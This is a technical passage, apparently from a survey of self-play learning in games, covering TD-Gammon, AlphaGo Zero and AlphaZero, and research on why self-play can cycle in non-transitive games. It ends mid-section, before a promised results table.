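The earlier rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Against this player, rock earns −0.1, paper +0.3 and scissors −0.2. The player's average against a frozen copy of itself is therefore 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0, as it must be. Paper does better than that average and the other two throws do worse, so the update shifts probability towards paper. The copy then changes too, so repeated updates can make the strategy cycle instead of reaching the uniform mix.

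Each gradient estimate is noisy. To reduce the noise, Li and colleagues multiply the gradient for each game by $R - b$ instead of the return $R$, where the baseline $b$ estimates the return that the player's seat usually gets. If the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest, the usual return for that seat is +0.2, so a win counts as +0.8 and a loss as −1.2. The average update stays the same as long as $b$ doesn't depend on the moves in the game, but $b$ does need to depend on the seat because most games favour whoever moves first.

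### The automatic curriculum

A player who loses every game to a much stronger opponent, or wins every game against a much weaker one, cannot tell from the results which moves were better. In self-play, the opponent is always exactly as strong as the network being trained, so the difficulty rises as the network improves. Researchers call this an automatic curriculum.

Some arithmetic shows how much an even match helps. Score a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let $p$ be the probability of winning. The average result is $p$. The variance, which is the average squared distance of the result from $p$, is

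$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, the variance of a player's result is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability of winning. The variance is highest, at 0.25, when the players are equal, and falls to 0.0099 when one side wins 99% of its games. With $p$ as the baseline, each of the stronger player's wins then counts as +0.01 and each loss as −0.99, so it learns almost nothing from the 99 games in 100 that it wins.

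Low variance also means less noise, so one might think that a small improvement would be easier to see in a lopsided match. The trouble is that the improvement itself shows up less. Under the Elo formula, a small gain of $\delta$ in the log-odds of winning raises the win rate by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. The random error in a win rate measured over $n$ games is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing the first by the second gives

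$$\delta\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)},$$

so the number of games needed to detect a given gain in skill is proportional to $1/[p(1-p)]$. The table works this out for a gain of 20 Elo points.

| Win rate before | Variance | Win rate after gaining 20 points | Games needed, relative to an even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 52.9% | 1 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 77.1% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 91.0% | 2.8 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99.1% | 25 |

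The same figures apply to a player who loses 99% of the time. Opponents do not need to be perfectly matched, since a 75% win rate wastes little computation, but a very one-sided match wastes most of it.

Draws weaken the signal even between equals. If a draw counts as ½ and equal players draw a fraction $d$ of their games, the variance of the result falls to $(1-d)/4$, which is 0.05 at 80% draws. Variance also doesn't measure what a player learns from a game. Two equal copies can play close, informative games for months without reaching the kind of position in which both are weak.

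### TD-Gammon: learning from the next position

The basic loop gives every move by the winner the same credit, including the blunders. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon program that gets a more precise signal by learning after every move.

TD-Gammon's network takes a position and estimates the chances of four outcomes: an ordinary win for White or for Black, and a gammon (a win worth double) for either. To choose a move, the program scores the position after each legal move and picks the move that scores best for the side to play. During training, it chooses moves this way for both sides.

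Let $Y_t$ be one of the network's estimates at step $t$, and $w$ its adjustable weights. After each move, the program changes the weights by

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose White's estimated chance of winning rises from 55% to 60% after a move. The later estimate is closer to the end of the game and so probably more accurate, which suggests that the earlier one was too low. The update raises it slightly. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate one step further back gets half as large a correction, the one before that a quarter, and so on. With $\lambda = 0$, only the latest estimate changes.

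At the end of the game, the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$. Only this step gives the network real information about winning. Over many games, this information spreads backwards as the network learns to evaluate final positions, then the positions that lead to them, and eventually the opening.

Tesauro's network started with random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between humans. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned basic tactics such as hitting exposed pieces. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units and no built-in knowledge of backgammon strategy played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

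Later versions of TD-Gammon also received Neurogammon's hand-crafted features as input, and from version 2.0 the program looked two moves ahead. Against some of the best players in the world, version 1.0 lost a net 13 points over 51 games, version 2.0 lost 7 over 38, and version 2.1 lost one point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. These are small samples for a game with dice, but experts also changed how they played. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had played certain opening rolls with a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two rear pieces more highly, and after some players tried this successfully in tournaments, slotting almost disappeared.

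The network chose these moves using estimates that were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than the difference between a good move and a mediocre one. Tesauro explains that the positions a player chooses between are nearly identical, so the network's estimates are all off by about the same amount and it still ranks the positions correctly.

### AlphaGo Zero: learning from search

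TD-Gammon learned to evaluate positions and chose moves with a shallow search. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) uses a much deeper search and trains the network to reproduce the search's output. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single network that takes a position $s$ and returns a probability $p(a)$ for each move $a$ and a value $v$ between −1 and +1 that predicts the game's result for the player to move.

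Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. For every move it has considered in every position, it stores the number of visits $N$, the average value $Q$ of the positions reached through that move, and the network's original probability $P$. Each simulation has three stages:

- **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest $Q + U$, where
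$$U(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$
 The bonus $U$ favours moves that the network likes and that the search has rarely tried. The constant $c$ sets how much exploration takes place.
- **Expansion.** When the simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the network evaluates it and supplies probabilities for its moves.
- **Backup.** The program adds the new value to the averages along the path, from the viewpoint of whichever player made each move.

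When the search ends, each move gets a search probability $\pi_{\text{search}}(a)$ proportional to $N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$, where $N(s,a)$ is the move's visit count. The temperature $\tau$ is 1 for the first 30 moves of a training game, so the program picks moves in proportion to their visits. After that, $\tau$ is close to zero, and the program nearly always picks the most visited move.

A simplified example shows how the search can correct the network. Suppose there are two legal moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 90% and B 10%, but positions after A are worth 0 and positions after B are worth +0.5. With $c = 1$, the search tries A eight or nine times before it tries B. B then has the higher $Q$, so the search spends most of the remaining simulations there. After 1,600 simulations, A has about 70 visits and B about 1,530, so with $\tau = 1$ the search probabilities are roughly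 4% and 96%.

These become the training target. Once the game is over and the program knows the result $z$, which is +1 or −1 for the player to move, it adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_{\text{search}}(a)\,\log p(a) \;+\; c_0\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. In the example, it is about 2.2 before training and would be 0.18 if the probabilities matched exactly. The third, with a very small constant $c_0$, penalises large parameters, which helps prevent overfitting.

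A better network improves the next search, which produces better targets. These targets add information to the network's own estimates, because the search applies the exact rules, follows moves to the positions they lead to, and scores any finished games it reaches. The signal is also much richer than in the basic loop, because every position supplies a target for all the legal moves, and a good move in a lost game can still receive a higher probability.

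### Training and results

Besides using search, AlphaGo Zero departed from naive self-play in two ways. The best network so far, rather than the latest, generated the training games, and a new version replaced it only after winning more than 55% of 400 test games against it. The program also mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of every search, with a weight of 25%, so that even moves the network considered unlikely had a chance of being tried.

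AlphaGo Zero's first run started from random play and lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

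Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human expert games. It improved faster at first and predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play network did, but the self-play network beat it within the first 24 hours of training and ended up stronger.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search during play. In the final tournament, it had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the move its network rated highest, without searching. The lower rating is slightly below that of the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search.

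To play chess and shogi in addition to Go, AlphaZero dropped several features specific to Go, such as using rotated and reflected boards as extra training data. It predicted the average result so that it could handle draws, and it generated games with the latest network instead of testing networks to find the best one. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the chess run took 9 hours and 44 million games, and the shogi run 12 hours and 24 million games, with 800 simulations per move. The runs were this short because about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the games.

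In its first published chess match, AlphaZero lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, the leading program, with each side allowed one minute per move. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported longer matches, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move.

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|
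| Chess | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses |
| Shogi | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | won 91.2% of games |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | won 61% of games |

AlphaZero scored 57% of the points in chess, which corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points, so its win was less decisive than it looks. However, frequent draws in strong chess compress such differences.

AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second in chess, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It could manage with so few partly because its network directed the search to promising moves. The 2017 paper suggests that averaging also helped. Traditional chess programs assume that each side will play its best move, so a single badly misjudged position can decide the outcome of the search. AlphaZero averages its evaluations of many positions, so some of the network's errors cancel out.

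The same learning method worked for all three games, but each game needed its own network. *Learning to Play* notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

The network learns only from the positions that come up in its own games. Trudeau (2023) points out in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* that AlphaZero's search relies on accurate values for the positions in its tree, but their accuracy depends on which positions came up during training, and every training game begins from the opening position.

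Each unlikely move needed to reach a position makes that position much rarer in self-play. If a position arises only after five moves that the network plays 5% of the time each, it comes up in about three games out of ten million. If it takes ten such moves, it comes up in about one game in ten trillion, so it will almost certainly not appear even in 44 million games.

A shared misjudgement can make this worse. Suppose the network wrongly evaluates a certain sacrifice as losing. Neither copy plays it, so no result corrects the evaluation, and neither copy practises defending against it. An even score between the copies does not reveal the error. An outside opponent who plays the sacrifice may win easily.

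Backgammon partly avoids this problem because the dice push the players into a wide variety of positions. Tesauro warned that in a game without chance, a self-trained program might explore only a narrow part of the game and develop a terrible strategy that still works when it plays itself. He noted that researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go, and suggested random starting positions or random moves as remedies. AlphaGo Zero's noise is a similar remedy that makes single unusual moves more common, but a long sequence of them remains unlikely. Including past versions of the network as opponents also adds variety, but only from what the network has played before.

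### Sparse rewards and recorded starting positions

The signal also disappears if neither copy ever gets far enough to win by skill. Tesauro pointed out that random players in a game without dice may repeat moves forever and never reach a result. In many video games, a player must perform hundreds of actions in the right order before facing an interesting decision. In *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*, Boeckx and Neyt (2026) try to speed up learning by adding rewards during the game that leave the optimal policy unchanged.

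*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) starts some training games partway through, from positions in recorded games. Each training game begins from one of these positions with probability $\beta$, or from the normal start with probability $1-\beta$. The recorded players need to be competent enough to reach the important positions, but their strategy can be poor, because the agent doesn't copy their moves.

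To test this, they took two small card games, Kuhn poker and a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, and made every action hard to carry out. To take an action, the agent had to walk across a grid to the square that stood for it. It had either 10 or 20 steps, exactly enough for the shortest route. An agent that failed to arrive forfeited the game and received a payoff worse than any normal loss. Because the walking doesn't change the underlying card game, they could still calculate exploitability exactly.

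On a grid, at most two of the four directions bring the agent closer to a given square. A random walk therefore reaches a square 10 steps away at most about once in 1,000 attempts, and one 20 steps away at most about once in a million. Training lasted 16 million steps, enough for roughly a million 20-step walks.

Without the walking, all settings reached similarly low exploitability. With 10 steps of walking, ordinary self-play at Goofspiel stalled at an exploitability of about 4 to 6. With 20 steps, it did not learn and stayed at about 6, while training from recorded positions continued to improve. Starting every game from a recorded position worked better than starting half of them that way, probably because games from the normal start nearly always ended in a forfeit.

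Starting training from recorded positions can distort a game with hidden information. In the earlier game with one high or low card, player 1 at equilibrium bets with every high card and a third of low cards, so three in four bets are made with a high card. Suppose the recorded player bet with every card, and training always starts just after the bet. Then only half the bets are made with a high card, and player 2 learns to call every time. In the real game, player 1 can respond by never bluffing, and earn half a chip per game instead of a third.

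Lanier and colleagues built a game to produce this error. When all training games began from recorded positions, exploitability stayed above 0.7 even without any walking. They removed most of the error by starting half the games normally and giving the network an input that marked how each game had started. The network could then learn a separate policy for the real game while reusing skills learned from the recorded positions. There was little sign of the error in Kuhn poker and Goofspiel.

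These experiments favour the method in one respect. The recorded games came from a program that chose its card actions at random and always walked correctly, so they covered the small card games well. Records of human play in a large video game might miss important situations.

### Strong play and perfect play

Beating every available opponent doesn't prove that a program plays perfectly. But if a computer can solve the game exactly, researchers can check each move against perfect play. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on two such games, Connect Four and Chomp.

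In Chomp, two players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board. The chosen square disappears along with all the squares below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left corner loses. The solver gives each position a Grundy number, which is the smallest non-negative integer not assigned to any position reachable in one move. A position is lost for the player to move exactly when its Grundy number is 0, so a winning move is one that leaves the opponent in a position numbered 0.

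On square boards, the first player has a simple winning strategy. They take the square diagonally next to the corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copy each of the opponent's moves in the row onto the column, or the reverse. In the recorded games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the agent had learned this strategy and made the right move at every turn where it could win. It failed on slightly rectangular boards, where copying doesn't work.

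The table compares standard training with a version that added a loss term to reward agreement with the solver's best moves. It shows how often the agents chose one of those moves, in 60 complete games per row and in a few dozen randomly generated positions.

| Game and training | Best moves in full games | Games without a mistake | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, standard | 79% | 0 of 60 | 59% |
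| Connect Four, with solver | 85% | 0 of 60 | 77% |
| Chomp 9×10, standard | 61% | 0 of 60 | 50% |
| Chomp 9×10, with solver | 95% | 34 of 60 | 100% |
| Chomp 10×11, standard | 47% | 0 of 60 | 40% |
| Chomp 10×11, with solver | 100% | 60 of 60 | 83% |

The standard agent's first move was wrong in every rectangular Chomp game. In Connect Four, its first mistake came on average within the first two moves. This test is strict, however, because the solver ranks faster wins higher, so a move that keeps a forced win but delays it counts as a mistake.

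Kong and colleagues suggest that errors by both copies corrupt the training signal. In the Connect Four games, the standard agent reached 814 positions that were lost for the player to move, but that player won 117 of them because the other copy played badly. The network then learned to value those positions as wins. These values fairly predict results between two flawed copies, but they are wrong for perfect play. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, since such wins were slightly more common in the Connect Four agent trained with the solver, even though that agent played better.

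The agents also trained on far fewer games than AlphaZero. The Chomp agent played 7,000 games and the Connect Four agent played 14,000, while AlphaZero played about 3,000 times as many as the Connect Four agent when it learned chess. Much longer training might remove many of the mistakes. A solver can't help with every game, because nobody has one for chess or Go.

Some games may stay difficult for self-play. Zhou and Riis (2022) found in *Impartial Games* that AlphaZero-style learning struggles with Nim, in which players take counters from several heaps. One can tell who is winning by writing the heap sizes in binary and checking whether every column contains an even number of ones. Removing a single counter can change the result of this check, so nearly identical positions can have opposite values. In backgammon, by contrast, similar positions usually have similar values, so a network that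 generalises from one to the next gets most of them nearly right.

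## Why self-play can go in circles

In naive self-play, each version of a policy learns to beat the version before it. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that this approach assumes a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. Where the assumption fails, a policy can win every match against its previous version and still end up where it started.

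### Best responses in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a policy always plays rock, and each round of training replaces the current policy with the best response to it. The first round produces a policy that always plays paper, the second produces scissors, and the third produces rock again.

Each version wins every game against the one before it, so anyone who tracked only those matches would think the versions were steadily improving. But exploitability stays at 1, the worst possible value. From the second round on, each version loses every game to the one from two rounds earlier. Researchers call a relation that forms this kind of cycle non-transitive.

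Changing the strategy in smaller steps doesn't prevent the cycling. The earlier 50/30/20 player shifts towards paper, but once paper is common, scissors earns the most, and once scissors is common, rock does.

### Circling with small gradient steps

In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and player 1 wins if the sides match. If player 1 shows heads with probability ½ + x and player 2 with probability ½ + y, player 1's average payoff is 4xy. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) analyses a simpler version in which the payoff is xy, and x and y can be any numbers. Player 1 changes x to raise the payoff, and player 2 changes y to lower it. At the equilibrium, both x and y are zero.

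The payoff rises with x at rate y, so player 1 moves x at that rate. Player 2 does the opposite with y:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -x.$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2 + y^2) = 2xy - 2yx = 0.$$

The players therefore circle the equilibrium at a constant distance and complete a lap every 2π units of time. A computer has to take steps of some finite size s. If both players move simultaneously,

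$$x_{t+1} = x_t + s\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - s\,x_t,$$

and when we square and add these, the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+s^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

Every step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+s^2}$. With s = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step and doubles in $\ln 2 / \ln\sqrt{1.01} \approx 139$ steps, or a little over two laps. It grows because each step follows a straight line tangent to the circle and so ends outside it. Reducing s to 0.01 cuts the growth from 37% per lap to 3%, but no step size brings the players closer to the equilibrium.

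The result changes if the players take turns, so that player 2 responds to the new x instead of the old one. The quantity $x^2 + sxy + y^2$ then stays exactly constant, and for small steps the path is an ellipse that is almost a circle. The players no longer spiral outwards, but they still don't converge.

### Why the average can converge when the last policy doesn't

A player who circles the equilibrium spends as much time on one side of it as on the other, so the average position can be close to the equilibrium even though the current one never is. The update rule makes this precise. Each step changes x by $s\,y_t$, so adding up T steps gives

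$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} y_t = \frac{x_T - x_0}{sT}.$$

If x stays within fixed bounds, the average of y shrinks in proportion to 1/T. When training starts at distance 1 from the origin and uses alternating steps of size 0.1, each coordinate of the average is within about 0.002 of zero after 10,000 steps. The last iterate, the position at the end of training, is still about 1 away from the origin.

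Averaging helps only if the path stays bounded. With simultaneous steps, x grows exponentially, faster than the T in the denominator, and Gidel and colleagues prove that the average diverges too.

Most self-play programs keep the last network and discard the earlier ones, so a guarantee about the average policy doesn't directly cover the policy they deploy. Fictitious play uses the average, while regularised updates change the learning dynamics so that the last iterate converges.

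### Recurrence in continuous time

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that a large family of learning methods cycles in this way. In these methods, each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned, and plays the mix that maximises this total minus a penalty that discourages extreme mixes. One penalty gives a form of gradient ascent. Another gives multiplicative weights, which raises the probabilities of actions that earn more than the player's current average and lowers the others.

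The theorem covers continuous-time learning in finite two-player zero-sum games that have an equilibrium in which both players give every action a positive probability. From almost every starting point, the policies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. This holds even if the two players use different penalties.

The proof combines two facts about the differences between the running totals. First, a region of starting points in the space of these differences may change shape as it moves, but its volume stays the same, because a player's payoffs don't depend on that player's own probabilities. Second, a certain quantity stays constant along each path, which keeps the path within bounds. Poincaré showed in 1890 that almost every path in such a system keeps coming back close to its starting point.

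In rock-paper-scissors, the constant quantity is the product of the three throws' probabilities. When a policy trains against its own copy with multiplicative weights in continuous time, each probability grows at a percentage rate equal to that throw's payoff. The three payoffs always add up to zero, so the product never changes. It is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03 for the 50/30/20 player and about 0.037 for the uniform mix, so the player can't reach the uniform mix. Each throw's probability swings between about 18% and 52% forever, and the exploitability swings between about 0.15 and 0.30.

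A player can circle like this and still have very little regret, which is the extra payoff per unit of time that the best single action would have earned in hindsight. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that regret falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the elapsed time t, whatever the opponent does. In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret for both players forces the time averages of their policies towards equilibrium, but it does not force their current policies there.

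If no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually stop using the actions that appear in no equilibrium, and then cycle among the rest. This second theorem needs slightly stronger conditions on the penalty. In the earlier one-card betting game, player 1 learns to bet with every high card and keeps doing so, but how often it bluffs keeps changing. When player 1 bluffs often, player 2 learns to call. Player 1 then learns to stop bluffing, player 2 learns to fold, and player 1 starts bluffing again. The policies converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is deterministic.

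### Drift to the boundary with finite steps

Real programs learn in finite steps, and the outcome is usually worse than a closed loop. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) show in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that if the game has an equilibrium that uses every action, players using multiplicative weights move away from it and towards the boundary, where some probabilities are close to zero. The result also covers players with different step sizes, step sizes that shrink over time, and other penalties.

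Rock-paper-scissors again shows why. Let $u_i$ be the payoff of throw i against the current policy. One update with step size η changes each probability to

$$x_i \leftarrow \frac{x_i\,e^{\eta u_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_i x_i\,e^{\eta u_i}.$$

The payoffs add up to zero, so the update divides the product of the probabilities by $Z^3$. Since $e^z \ge 1+z$, we have $Z \ge 1 + \eta\sum_i x_i u_i$. The sum is the policy's average payoff against its own copy, which is zero, so $Z$ is at least 1. Among mixes that use all three throws, $Z$ equals 1 only at the uniform mix, so from any other starting mix the product falls at every step. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first update of the 50/30/20 player lowers the product by only 0.06%, but later updates never reverse the drop, and the policy spends longer and longer stretches playing one throw almost exclusively.

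Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, ran gradient self-play on rock-paper-scissors for 5,000 steps and measured the final policy's exploitability exactly. The average over ten runs was 1.999 out of a worst possible 2, on the scale that omits the division by two. For matching pennies, the average was 1.998.

*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that even in a random version of the algorithm, once the players leave any region that stays clear of the boundary, the expected time until they return is infinite. This result assumes an equilibrium that plays every action with a positive, rational probability.

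*Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) studies gradient descent with a fixed step size in games with two players, two actions each, and a single equilibrium in which both players mix their actions. Unless play starts at the equilibrium, from some point on at least one player is using a deterministic policy at every step. The time average of the players' strategies still converges to the exact equilibrium.

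The proof follows the running payoff totals, which spiral outward around the equilibrium. Each lap adds a constant amount to their distance from the equilibrium and takes a number of steps proportional to that distance. Completing k laps therefore takes a number of steps proportional to k², so the distance grows only as the square root of the number of steps. Dividing by the number of steps to get an average makes the error shrink toward zero as the steps increase.

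### Splitting a game into transitive and cyclic parts

Most games are neither a pure ladder of skill nor a pure ring. Balduzzi and colleagues show how to separate the two. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the payoff to agent v against agent w, such as v's win rate minus 50%. They call a game transitive if every agent has a rating f and the payoff is exactly the difference,

$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

A game is called cyclic if every agent's payoff, averaged over all possible opponents, is zero. An agent that beats some opponents must then lose to others.

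Every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game. If an agent's rating f(v) is its average payoff against all agents, the transitive part of v's payoff against w is the rating difference f(v) − f(w). Subtracting these differences leaves a game in which every agent's average payoff is zero, so that game is cyclic.

One example is the three Go programs that formed a ring in the earlier comparison of rating systems. The table gives each result as the first program's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points.

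| Match | Result | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo value version v. policy version | +20.0 | −6.7 | +26.7 |
| AlphaGo policy version v. Zen | +50.0 | +23.3 | +26.7 |
| Zen v. AlphaGo value version | +10.0 | −16.7 | +26.7 |

With three agents, the cyclic part is always a perfectly even game of rock-paper-scissors. Here it is larger than the transitive part in all three matches.

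The split depends on the set of agents, because the ratings are averages over that set. It can also produce a cyclic part where no ring exists. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C and A always beats C, with each win worth 1. The ratings are then 2/3, 0 and −2/3, which gives A a predicted payoff of 4/3 against C. The actual payoff is 1, so the remainder is a ring of strength 1/3, even though A is the best agent and C the worst. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes real-world games in its subtitle as "transitive, not additive".

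### The disc game

The standard example of a purely cyclic game is the disc game. Each agent is a point $v = (v_1, v_2)$ in a disc, and its payoff against w is

$$\phi(v,w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1.$$

This is the extra term from multidimensional Elo on its own, so an agent again beats any opponent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Agents further from the centre win and lose by larger margins, and an agent at the centre ties with everyone.

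Self-play in the disc game follows the same equations as the payoff xy. The payoff improves fastest if v moves in the direction $(w_2, -w_1)$, and in self-play w is a copy of v, so the update is

$$v \leftarrow v + s\,(v_2, -v_1).$$

The agent moves at right angles to the line from the centre and spirals outwards until it reaches the edge of the disc, where it can only go round. With s = 0.1, a lap takes about 63 updates. Every version beats the one before it, but the agent beats its original version only for the first 31 updates, then loses to it for about as many, and then beats it again.

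The same formula can produce a ranking. If all the agents lie on one side of a line through the centre, their order by angle determines who beats whom, so there are no rings. If they lie on a straight line that misses the centre, the payoff is exactly a difference in ratings. *On the Limitations of Elo* therefore proposes a different split, in which any table of measured results is a sum of disc games, at most one of them transitive. The largest disc game then indicates whether the original game is mainly a ranking or mainly a ring.

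The coordinates sometimes have a recognisable meaning. According to *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025), in Kuhn poker they correspond to how honestly a player bets and how much the player doubts the opponent's bets.

### The spinning top

Czarnecki and colleagues compare the games people enjoy to a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of styles that beat one another in cycles at that skill level. They argue informally that games have this shape because people keep playing a game only if practice brings progress and several styles are viable, and because differences in style matter less as players get stronger.

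Their main theorem shows that most real games contain enormous rings. Suppose each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. Then the game contains a ring of $2^n$ policies, rounded down to a whole number. The construction works as follows:

1. Give each policy a number, and write a table that fixes which policy should beat which. Any table will do, including one that forms a single long ring.
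2. Each policy spends its opening moves spelling out its own number in a code that all of them share.
3. It decodes the opponent's number and looks up the result in the table.
4. Both policies then play to produce that result, which means that one of them loses on purpose.

Rock-paper-scissors allows no signalling, because the first move ends the game. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 policies. For Go, Czarnecki and colleagues give each player half the board, with 180 points to fill in any order. There are 180! possible orders, enough to signal more than 1,000 bits. Either result remains possible because a player can always resign. A ten-minute video game where each player can choose between two harmless movements 60 times a second allows 36,000 bits.

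The theorem proves that huge rings exist somewhere, but it doesn't show that a learning program would enter one, and it doesn't establish the shape of the top. Tic-tac-toe provides a little more support for that shape. Czarnecki and colleagues restricted the policies to those that look a certain number of moves ahead, and the guaranteed ring length fell rapidly as that number increased.

The nine games studied were tic-tac-toe, a version of tic-tac-toe where three in a row loses, Connect Four, 3×3 Hex, 3×3 Go, 4×4 Go, 3×3 Quoridor, 4×4 Quoridor, and StarCraft II. For each game except StarCraft II, the researchers built about 1,000 agents from standard search programs. They varied the random seeds and how far the programs searched, and included some agents that tried to lose.

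To measure width, they computed an equilibrium of the metagame between the agents and grouped all the agents in that equilibrium. They removed this group, found the equilibrium of the remaining agents, and repeated the process until no agents were left. A large group means many styles balance one another at that level. In all nine games, the largest groups contained agents of middling strength.

Some games didn't have this shape. In Colonel Blotto, where players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, the groups kept growing with skill because stronger players have to mix over more allocations. Kuhn poker looked similar. This matters because small poker games are a common test for self-play methods, and players still bluff as they improve.

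The paper acknowledges that the test has limits. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than $10^{567}$ distinct deterministic policies, so 1,000 agents from a few search programs are a tiny, uneven sample. The StarCraft II agents came from AlphaStar's own training, in which later agents learned to beat earlier ones. The earliest agents therefore look as if they were designed to lose, and the bottom of the spinning-top shape for StarCraft II partly reflects how AlphaStar trained. Group sizes can also reflect how many agents fall at each level, and agents of equal strength can form rings by chance.

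### Evidence from Xiangqi

In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) looked for the same shape in human play. They took more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from an online platform, sorted the players into bands by Elo rating, and calculated how each band scored against every other. The groups were largest, and the three-way rings most numerous, at middle skill levels.

These results extend the idea to people and to a full-sized game, but they are rough. Each band averages over players with different styles, which can hide rings. Where players from two bands had never met, the researchers used the Elo prediction instead, and Elo predictions contain no rings. Other pairs of bands may have met only a few times, and chance results between evenly matched bands can produce false rings.

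Li and colleagues also found a cycle within a single program's training. They took three versions of an AlphaZero-style Xiangqi agent and played at least 100 games between each pair. The first version won 62% against the second, the second won 54% against the third, and the third won 63% against the first.

Two equal players could easily produce a 54% result over 100 games by chance. The case for non-transitivity is still strong. If draws are ignored, the other two results imply under the Elo formula that the third version should win about 73% of its games against the second, but it won about 46%. Three versions are too few to show how common such rings are, however. The agent as a whole also reached the level of a top human player, so a training run can contain rings and still make progress.

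### When naive self-play does not cycle

AlphaZero always trained against its latest network and became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go. One reason this worked may be that self-play cycles only when a game's cyclic part outweighs its transitive part, though the threshold can be surprisingly low.

To see this, add a rating to the disc game that makes agents better the closer they are to the centre:

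$$\phi(v,w) = -\tfrac{a}{2}\lVert v\rVert^2 + \tfrac{a}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + v_1w_2 - v_2w_1.$$

Self-play now pulls the agent inwards as well as pushing it sideways, and the pull is $a$ times as strong as the push. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the centre by $(1-sa)^2 + s^2$. With $s = 0.1$ and $a = 0.1$, this factor is 0.9901, so the distance halves in about 139 steps instead of doubling. A pull one tenth as strong as the push is therefore enough to bring the agent towards the centre, provided the steps are small. Regularised updates add such a pull to games that lack one.

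Another explanation, from Czarnecki and colleagues, is that search, a well-chosen network design, or initial training on human games may let an agent start high up the spinning top, where fewer styles compete. This fits AlphaZero's success but remains a hypothesis.

Savcı tested naive self-play on four board games, using a policy gradient method without search. The table shows how often a new opponent trained to beat each frozen policy wins, so lower is better. The final column gives results for the better of two methods that pull the policy towards its own recent past.

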